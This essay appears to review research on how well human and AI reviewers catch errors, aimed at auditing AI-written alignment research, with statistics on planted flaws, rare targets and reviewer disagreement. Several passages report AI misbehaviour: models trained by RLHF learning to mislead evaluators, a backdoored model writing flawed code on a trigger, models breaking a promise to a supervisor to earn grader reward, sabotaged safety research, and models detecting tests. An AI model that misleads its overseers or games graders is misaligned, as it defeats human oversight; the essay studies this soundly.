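The conclusion of a paper can affect how many errors reviewers notice. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest entry from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of one study, identical except that one reported a positive main finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods.

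A report that a safety technique works is also a positive finding, and reviewers might check it less strictly than a report of failure. If agents began to report more successes, the catch rate could fall for that reason alone. Testers can guard against this by planting flaws in both kinds of study and measuring the catch rate for each separately.

### Machine-learning papers and AI reviewers

Human reviewers in machine learning have done even worse on at least one planted error. Nihar Shah, who later co-wrote *FLAWS*, planted errors in three papers sent to conference reviewers. One error was blatant, one less apparent and one extremely subtle. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) reports that, on the paper with the blatant error, 54 reviewers made no comment on the flawed part, 19 thought it was sound and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". Those counts leave out five of the 79 reviewers,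 but Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, also report that one review in 79 flagged the error.

That is a catch rate of about 1%, compared with roughly 30% at the BMJ. The 1% figure comes from a single error, and another error in the same paper might have given a very different rate, so the comparison doesn't show that machine-learning reviewers are thirty times worse.

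Kim and colleagues add that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could identify certain flaws in the same experiment. Xi and colleagues describe an early test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled when researchers asked it to review a paper, but did better when they asked it specifically to find errors.

For this reason *FLAWS* asks models only to find errors. It contains 713 paper-error pairs, and each model ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the right passage in its top three 19% of the time and in its top ten 39% of the time. Xi and colleagues want models to suggest suspicious passages for reviewers to check. A reviewer who checked GPT-5's top ten passages for each paper would still miss most of the errors.

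Later tests on other papers produced higher scores. The table gives the share of planted errors that the weakest and strongest AI systems caught in each test. For *FLAWS*, the table counts only each system's first ten suggestions.

| Test | Errors planted | Weakest system | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, machine learning | 713 | 20% | 39% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 30% | 71% |
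| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 1% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 2% | 81% |

The rise from 39% to 81% on machine-learning papers doesn't reliably measure progress, because Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models but also kept some easy errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Xi and colleagues had filtered out easy errors.

The share of errors caught depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the errors and GPT-5.5 caught 64%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini caught 51% and GPT-5.5 caught 81%. The two weakest systems were small models trained specifically to review papers.

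Newer models do not always catch more errors. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort caught 56 of the 100 errors in Litvak's psychology test, and its successor GPT-5.5 caught 71. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, but the later Opus 4.8, with extended thinking, caught 52. Litvak cautions that gaps of a few errors mean little in a test of this size.

High catch rates came with many comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Most of the other comments could be fair, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not check them, and a person who relied on this system would need to.

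Zubeldia and colleagues checked AI systems' complaints about untouched papers. On machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were clearly false, compared with 3% of their general complaints across both fields. A human reviewer would therefore have to check the mathematics before accepting most of those mathematical complaints, which is the kind of work the tool was supposed to save.

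AI systems also found some types of error much more easily than others. The strongest system on machine-learning papers caught 91% of both numerical and mathematical errors, but only 58% of the errors in how a paper described its sources. The deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test included a psychology paper's statements about preregistration (recording the analysis plan in advance) and about whether it reported all its measures.

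A reviewer can notice citation errors, missing disclosures and perhaps the context errors that BMJ reviewers missed only by comparing the paper with something outside it, such as an earlier study or a standard of good practice, whereas an arithmetic error contradicts other numbers in the paper. If alignment research follows the same pattern, people and AI systems may both be worst at noticing missing control experiments.

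### People working with AI

The gap between the best AI reviewer's 81% and the 30% from the BMJ doesn't show that machines now check research better than people, because the two groups reviewed papers with different errors. Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their altered papers to human reviewers. The tasks also differed, since a doctor may stop after finding three fatal flaws, while a model instructed to list everything would continue.

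*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviewers more directly, although without planted errors. Forty-five scientists assessed reviews by both of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for examining a study's code and finding discrepancies. This could be an advantage in alignment research, where much of an agent's work is code and a reviewer short of time may read only the write-up.

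The largest experiment on reviewers who use AI took place at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Average scores, reviewers' confidence and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) were almost the same under the two policies.

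The experiment had no planted flaws, so the groups could have made similar decisions while catching different shares of the errors. Reviewers with AI help might have caught more errors in some papers and fewer in others. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. A team that wants to know how well its researchers check work without AI can't just ask them not to use it. It would have to run that part of the test on computers without access to a model.

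### Tests on alignment research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-assisted human auditors could tell deliberately corrupted safety research from honest research. The auditors did not do significantly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59.

A 2025 paper proposed a blinded test of safety researchers, which its author describes in a later post, *Preparing for Automated Alignment*. Testers would give a group of researchers faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, and see whether they caught the flaws. The author reasoned that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find complex ones, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. The author thought the closest existing work was an experiment in which several teams examined a model that others had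 tampered with.

The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously pursuing it, but still considers a similar test worth trying. The post does not give reasons. One difficulty is that researchers who catch every simple flaw may still miss complex ones, so a good result would not show that their checking is reliable. The medical trials also show that competent reviewers routinely miss serious errors in straightforward papers, so a poor result would be hard to interpret without knowing how the same people do on research not written by AI.

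### The missing baseline

If safety researchers caught 30% of the flaws planted in AI-generated studies, they would be doing about as well as BMJ reviewers did two decades ago on papers written by people. That score alone would not show that reviewers had become worse at finding flaws, or that AI had made research harder to check. It might still be far too low for the decision at hand. If 20% of submissions had one flaw each and reviewers wrongly rejected 10% of the sound ones, about 16% of the accepted studies would be flawed.

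Medicine has coped with low catch rates partly because peer review is not its only check. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* says that scientists reach a correct understanding through repeated peer review and replication. Errors that reviewers miss can surface when other researchers rerun a study, or build on it and find that their own work fails. Nobody knows exactly how much peer review contributes. Smith observed in 1997 that nobody had ever compared peer review with a system in which editors publish what they want and let readers criticise it.

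The later checks are also slow and incomplete. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* notes that nobody has had time to replicate recent papers, and that journals often don't publish negative studies that would overturn a positive finding. It also cites a project that compared 67 recent trials in the top five medical journals with their original plans. In 58 trials, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones.

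So the same 30% can be tolerable in one field and dangerous in another. If agents produce alignment studies faster than anyone can replicate them, and a company acts on the results within weeks, alignment research depends more on review than medicine did. Agents could also make some replication easier, since they can rerun an experiment overnight. That would expose faulty code and lucky results but do little to catch a bad inference, because people could draw the same wrong conclusion from the second run.

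To detect whether human checking has become less reliable, testers need a comparison. They can, for example, plant similar flaws in two sets of alignment studies on similar topics, one by people and one by AI agents, and give both to the same reviewers without saying which is which. If reviewers catch 30% of the flaws in each set, the agents' work is no harder to check than people's, at least for flaws of that kind. If they catch 30% in the people's studies and 10% in the agents', the gap is evidence that the agents' work is harder to check, even though 30% is also a low rate.

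Testers also need more than two rounds. The untrained BMJ reviewers found about 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.13 in the second and 2.71 in the third. Testers who had stopped after the second paper would have reported that the reviewers' catch rate had fallen by almost a fifth. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the loss of weak reviewers can't explain the fall. The errors in the second paper may have been harder to find.

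A real decline in the catch rate is harder to detect when the rate starts low. A test needs about 118 planted flaws per round to detect a fall from 30% to 15%, but only about 40 to detect a fall from 60% to 30%. If each reviewer reads a study with nine flaws and *ρ* is 0.12, as in the BMJ trial, the 118 rises to about 231, which requires 26 reviewers per round. If only one reviewer in 79 notices an error at the start, the catch rate can hardly fall, so testers who want a warning need flaws that reviewers can still find.

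Part of the baseline can be gathered later, since alignment papers from before 2025 will still exist in five years, but testers can't go back and test today's reviewers. Many of those reviewers learned to judge alignment research by doing it themselves, while their successors may learn mostly by reading what agents produce. If nobody measures what share of planted flaws today's reviewers catch, a later team that catches 20% won't know whether reviewers used to do better.

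## Whether planted flaws resemble the errors AI researchers make

An 80% catch rate on planted flaws implies a similar rate on the errors that AI agents make by accident only if accidental errors are as easy to notice as planted ones and reviewers read as carefully in their ordinary work as they do in the test. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Errors unlike human ones

People who plant flaws mostly think of mistakes that people make. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make other kinds too, because models work differently from human minds. Their example of a test file whose name gives away the test is easy to fix once somebody looks at the name, but other leaks would be harder to see. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model under study might detect that an AI-written scenario is a test even though nothing in it looks suspicious to a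 person. The results would seem normal, but they would only show how the model behaves when it detects a test. A human tester would be unlikely to think of planting such a flaw.

Having a language model write the flaws, as Xi and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. The model can deliberately plant only errors that it recognises, and agents accidentally make some that it can't recognise.

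So far there is little evidence that agents make many such errors. Bowkis and colleagues also list errors that current models make, such as convincing but false proofs and unfinished work presented as better than it is. Human researchers make these errors too.

### Errors that survive human approval

Training on human approval could make accidental errors harder to catch than planted ones, even if every error were of a familiar kind. Suppose an agent's studies contain 80 errors that reviewers notice 90% of the time and 20 that they notice 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training then removes 60 of the more noticeable errors and none of the others, reviewers catch 20 of the remaining 40. Their catch rate falls to 50%, although the agent makes fewer errors and reviewers miss 20 instead of 26. A test that planted flaws in the original mix would still give a catch rate of 74%.

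Worse, training could also teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this in small models of the time (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training one model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then training a second model to score well on those predictions.

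The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. Both tasks had an answer key. The team tried two approval signals for the question-answering task, one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. They had too little human data for programming, so they imitated human checking. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

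Forty-five evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often their verdicts were wrong and what share of the wrong outputs they caught.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs caught before | Wrong outputs caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
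| Questions, task-specific signal | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general signal | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved of them more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. Many first scanned for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. When the team instead rewarded models for correctness, their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed approval signal caused the problem, rather than training in general.

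Wen and colleagues also directly compared deliberate errors with accidental ones. Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and tested it on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It identified the flawed code almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. A similar detector did little better than chance on programs written by the model trained with RLHF. Human reviewers may not fail in the same way, but the near-perfect score on deliberate errors was almost no guide to performance on accidental ones.

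The evaluators were students and freelancers who had a few minutes per item. An alignment researcher with a day might do much better. Models and training methods have also changed a lot since 2024. Much of the training now uses automated graders, such as programs that run tests on a model's code, which raises the newer question of whether models learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the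 reverse.

Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. For a version from early in the run, the copy whose documents said that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy whose documents said that the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

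The study covered a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of those tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated program, not a person. But if agents come to treat human reviewers the same way, their errors will tend to occur where reviewers don't look, and will shift when reviewers change what they check. A fixed pool of planted flaws would then resemble the agents' real errors less with each new model.

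### Errors that were already in a published paper

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) measured how well people notice errors that nobody planted. They used a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure because it contained many discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, it gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people.

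The team asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the report's tables and figures, which contained 39. On average, readers missed 95.3% of them. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the most commonly noticed one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative values.

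BMJ reviewers, by comparison, found about 30% of planted major errors. Much of the difference may come from the readers, since half of them were medical students and they typically spent 20 minutes. Only 30% of the readers later said they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables. But readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time still found only 11.5%.

The comparison can't show that natural errors are generally harder to find, because the two sets also differed in type. The BMJ's were mostly weaknesses in study design or reporting, while many of the natural errors were arithmetic mistakes. Still, it shows that natural errors need not be subtle to escape notice. Unlike newly planted flaws, these discrepancies had also already got past the journal's peer reviewers.

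### Rare flaws

Testers often plant flaws in half of the test items, because this gives them the most information per review. Flawed items may be much rarer in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

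Radiologists showed a similar difference in a real clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. This raised the share of X-rays showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The laboratory session alone would therefore have understated how often the clinic missed cancer. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study.

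One type of target can be rare even if targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often see coding errors might overlook a kind of bad inference that turns up once a year.

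Rarity mainly seems to change how much evidence people demand before they report something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts.

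People move along the same ROC curve to a stricter cut-off. So if research reviewers behave like these searchers, a test in which half the studies are flawed could give roughly the right area under the curve and still overstate the share of flaws they catch in ordinary work.

It isn't clear that reviewers miss more flaws when flaws are rare, as participants in visual search experiments have. Those participants looked at pictures, usually for seconds, and knew what they were looking for. A reviewer may spend hours on a study and can go back to a doubtful passage. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and miss far fewer of them if they can correct their answers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

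Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift when people were not told after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers of research seldom find out that quickly, if at all. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they counted more things as targets as real targets became rare. A reviewer who sees mostly sound work might similarly start to object to trivial faults.

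The effect also depends on how rare flaws are. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. If a fifth of agents' studies are flawed, the effect should be smaller. A test in which half the studies are flawed probably still overstates the catch rate, but no experiment on research review shows by how much.

### Making the test more realistic

Testers could address several of these problems by planting errors that agents really made and people later discovered. The test could then include unfamiliar kinds of error as soon as an example is known. But these errors would come from older models and exclude any that nobody has found. The errors that took longest to find are probably the most useful, since they are most like the ones still hidden.

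Testers could also let agents make their own mistakes on questions that already have answers, as Wen and colleagues did with puzzles. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking harder questions from research projects that people completed after the agent's training data ended. Agents would work on the same problems, and reviewers who did not know the outcome would judge the results. The errors would be natural, but this method can't test the most important question, whether a new model will be safe once a company deploys it, because nobody knows the answer yet.

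Another option is to have models search for kinds of error that reviewers tend to overlook, and to plant those. Somebody still has to confirm that each one is an error, so the test would leave out errors that neither people nor models can recognise.

Testers can deal with rarity by planting flaws at a low rate in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. A low rate makes the test slow, however. A round of 170 planted flaws, enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, would require 17,000 studies if 1% of them contained a planted flaw, or 3,400 if 5% did.

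Regular planting can also change what reviewers notice. Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar system on students who searched for a rare T or a rare O among other letters. Planting extra targets helped the students find more of the real ones. But when every planted target was the same letter, the students became no better at finding the other letter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

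If research reviewers respond as these students did, planting flaws would raise their measured catch rate by making them better at finding the kinds of flaw that testers plant, but it would not help them find other errors.

None of these methods can sample errors that nobody has ever found. Let *u* be the share of real errors that are of a kind nobody has yet recognised, and suppose that reviewers never catch these. Then:

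actual catch rate = (1 − *u*) × catch rate for known kinds of error

Suppose half of the errors AI researchers make are of unknown kinds, and reviewers catch 60% of the known kinds but none of the unknown ones. The reviewers would catch only 30% of all errors, but a test using planted flaws of known kinds would still give a catch rate of 60%.

Later discoveries can show that *u* was above zero, but not how large it still is. Before their study began, Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies in the trial report from a prolonged analysis. Their 260 readers found two more, and nobody knows whether any remain.

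### What passing and failing show

Because known errors are probably easier to catch than unknown ones, a bad result on a planted-flaw test is more informative than a good one. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its reviewers are reliable enough for the decision at hand. Suppose also that reliable reviewers would pass the test 95% of the time, and unreliable ones 60% of the time because the flaws are easy to catch. Passing would then raise the probability that the reviewers are reliable only to 61%, while failing would lower it to 11%.

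Reviewers' failure to catch planted flaws is strong evidence only if the test was fair. The flaws have to matter, since a reviewer may reasonably ignore a trivial slip. Reviewers also need a reason to report everything they see, which the BMJ reviewer who stopped after three fatal flaws did not have. Finally, the team needs a baseline from similar reviewers.

Harder and more realistic planted flaws make a pass more informative. If reliable reviewers passed a test 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%, a pass would raise the probability that a reviewer is reliable from 50% to 80%. But testers would have to guess the 20% figure, because measuring it would require reviewers already known to be unreliable on real errors, including errors that nobody has found.

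## Disagreement between human and AI judgments

Planted-flaw tests take a lot of work to prepare, and they include only errors that somebody already knows about. Measuring disagreement takes less work. A person and an AI reviewer each judge the same study sound or flawed, and the team counts how often their verdicts differ. The team can use every study that has both verdicts, and the errors in those studies are ones that agents really made.

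Reviewers have to record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. If they read the AI's verdict first, they may adopt it, and the number of disagreements would then measure how much people defer to the tool.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the raw disagreement rate, the share of studies on which the human and AI verdicts differ. This rate can look low when both reviewers pass nearly everything. If two reviewers each pass 90% of studies at random, without reading them, they will both pass 81% and both reject 1%, so they will disagree on only 18%.

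Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 85% of studies, κ is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Two reviews can also reach the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* points out. Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms in that study had no similar human counterpart. A team should therefore compare the flaws each reviewer names as well as the verdicts.

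### How much experts disagree with each other

Disagreement between a person and an AI is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people disagree. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, measured human disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, they disagree on about 25% of all papers. They would disagree on 37.5% if they chose at random, so Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.33.

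Experts may agree even less about research done by AI. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to plan and carry out an analysis of public genetic data to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts independently rated the overall quality of 21 anonymised outputs on a seven-point scale. Their intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree on which items are better and near 0 when they don't, was −0.15.

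The two experts' ratings differed by only 0.67 points on average, so they roughly agreed on how good the outputs were in general, but not on which were better. Yao and colleagues caution that negative values can occur in small samples when the items differ little in quality. But the study tested whether giving the AI a package of research skills improved its work, and the 0.39-point difference it found was smaller than the average gap between the experts.

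If two experts can't agree on which analysis is better, an AI reviewer that disagrees with one of them may be no worse than the other expert. So it helps to measure human-human and human-AI disagreement on the same items. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers rated the relevance of 280 papers. Agreement (κ) was 0.31 between the researchers and ranged from −0.008 to 0.172 between a researcher and an AI model. The AI models seem to have applied different criteria from the people, but this doesn't show that either side was wrong, because relevance has no answer key. Some fuzzy tasks in alignment research don't have one either.

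### Why the rate cannot identify the weaker judge

Now suppose that every study really is either sound or flawed. Let *h* be the share of studies that the human reviewer judges correctly and *a* the share that the AI judges correctly. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent:

disagreement = *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers studies on which only the human is right, and the second covers those on which only the AI is right. The table shows the formula's results for three pairs of reviewers.

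| Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Disagreement | Disputes in which the human is right | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 95% | 32% | 11% | 2.2% |

These could be the same team in three successive years. In the first year, its AI reviewer is mediocre, and by the second it is as accurate as the people. In the third, the research is harder to judge, and people's accuracy falls to 70%, while a newer AI reviewer reaches 95%. The disagreement rate falls from 34% to 18%, then rises to 32%. A team that looked only at this rate might conclude that its AI reviewer had become mediocre again and ignore it, even though it was now much more accurate than the people.

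The disagreement rate can also change when the share of flawed studies changes, even if neither reviewer gets better or worse at judging them. Suppose the human and the AI each catch 60% of flawed studies, wrongly reject 10% of sound ones, and make their errors independently. They disagree on 48% of flawed studies and 18% of sound ones. If the share of flawed studies rises from 20% to 40%, the overall disagreement rate rises from 24% to 30%.

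When two reviewers disagree on a study, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, even if their errors are not independent. If they disagree on 34% of studies, at least one of them is wrong on 17% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to build an alarm that needs no answer key. If the alarm goes off, at least one judge must fall short of a required accuracy, but the alarm doesn't identify which one. It does not go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer.

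### Settling disputed cases

To find out who is failing, a team can settle a sample of disputes with a slower, more reliable check. It might rerun the experiment, give a panel of experts several days with the study, or have a computer verify a proof. Ten settled disputes could be enough to tell the first row of the table from the last. If the human is 90% accurate and the AI 70%, the human will be right in at least six of the ten about 96% of the time. If the human is 70% accurate and the AI 95%, that will happen less than 0.1% of the time.

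Skipping this step and treating the human verdict as correct can bias estimates of the AI's errors. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers may assume that a senior clinician is always right and so get biased estimates of everyone else's errors. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of computer diagnosis, which looks less accurate than it is when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as the truth. An AI reviewer with 95% accuracy would seem only 68% accurate if the team scored it against people with 70% accuracy.

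Treating the AI as correct causes a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When the specialists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors. Astra's answer was right in every case they corrected, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

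With weaker models, the same kind of mismatch usually meant that the AI was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21, and some of their errors would have been obvious to an expert. Both applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable. A dispute can therefore come from an error by the AI or the person, or from an ambiguous question.

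These disputes were relatively easy to settle because the specialists could recheck a calculation. Agreement was also unusually informative, because two people who make separate mistakes in a long calculation rarely get the same wrong number. On a yes-or-no question about a study, however, any two wrong verdicts match. If a human and an AI both judge a flawed study to be sound, no dispute arises, so teams also need to recheck a random sample of the studies on which both reviewers agree. In the last row of the table, about one agreed verdict in 45 is wrong even though the reviewers' errors are independent.

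On fuzzy tasks, the slower check may just be more human judgment. A panel that spends a week judging whether an experiment's result will hold for a future model can make the same mistake as a reviewer who spends an hour.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating judges' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. They developed it for medical records, where different observers may record different things about the same patient.

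The method can start from the majority verdict on each case. It estimates each judge's error rates as if those verdicts were correct, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each case is to be flawed, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Researchers now apply the method to AI judges too, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes.

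A simplified version with three judges shows why this can work. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed studies, and that their errors are independent. For any two judges, let *s* be the share of studies on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The disagreement formula then becomes:

*s*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two judges' accuracies. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The solution for the first judge is:

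(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *s*₁₂ × *s*₁₃ / *s*₂₃

Suppose two people are each 70% accurate and an AI is 95% accurate. The people disagree with each other on 42% of studies, so *s* for that pair is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Each person disagrees with the AI on 32%, so *s* for each of those pairs is 0.36. For the AI, the right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.36/0.16 = 0.81. Its square root is 0.9, so the AI's estimated accuracy is 95%, which matches its true accuracy.

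If the people were 90% accurate and the AI 70%, the people would disagree with each other on only 18% of studies. Human–AI disagreement is almost the same in the two situations (32% and 34%), but human–human disagreement is more than twice as high when the people are the weaker judges. If the assumptions hold, a second human verdict on each study could therefore show whether the people or the AI are less accurate.

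One assumption is that the judges do better than guessing. The square root can be negative, so the same disagreement rates would arise if the people were right 30% of the time and the AI 5%. Hui and Walter's method has the same mirror-image solution, which they rule out using prior knowledge that at least one test has some practical value.

Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough if they assess two groups of cases with different shares of positives. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible pairs of results, whose shares must add up to 1, so each group provides three independent numbers and two groups provide six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each group.

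They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Other researchers had checked the same two tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture and found very close miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

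A research team could use an older agent's studies as one group and a newer agent's as the other. But the method assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both groups. That assumption is false if the newer agent's work is harder to judge, which is the change the team wants to detect.

### When judges share their mistakes

Both methods also assume that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But reviewers of research often learned from the same literature, and AI reviewers may have trained on much of the same text, so their errors may be correlated.

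When two judges tend to be wrong about the same studies, they disagree less often than the formula predicts:

disagreement = *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*) − 2*cov*

Here *cov* is the covariance between the two judges' errors.

Suppose a team uses one human reviewer with 90% accuracy and two AI reviewers with 70% accuracy. The AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with the human's. The AIs would disagree with each other on 42% of studies if their errors were independent, but the correlation reduces this to 8.4%. Each AI disagrees with the human on 34%. The three-judge formula would estimate that the AIs are 96% accurate and the human 68%. It would get the ranking backwards because it counts the agreement caused by the AIs' shared errors as evidence of their accuracy.

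There is good evidence that AI models share errors, and the problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the team measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

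similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the judges' accuracy rather than from how often they give each answer. Two judges who are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree 82% of the time. If half of the correct answers are "yes", their Cohen's kappa is 0.64, but their similarity on this measure is 0 because they share no more mistakes than their accuracy predicts. Goel's team also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for the probability a model gave each option.

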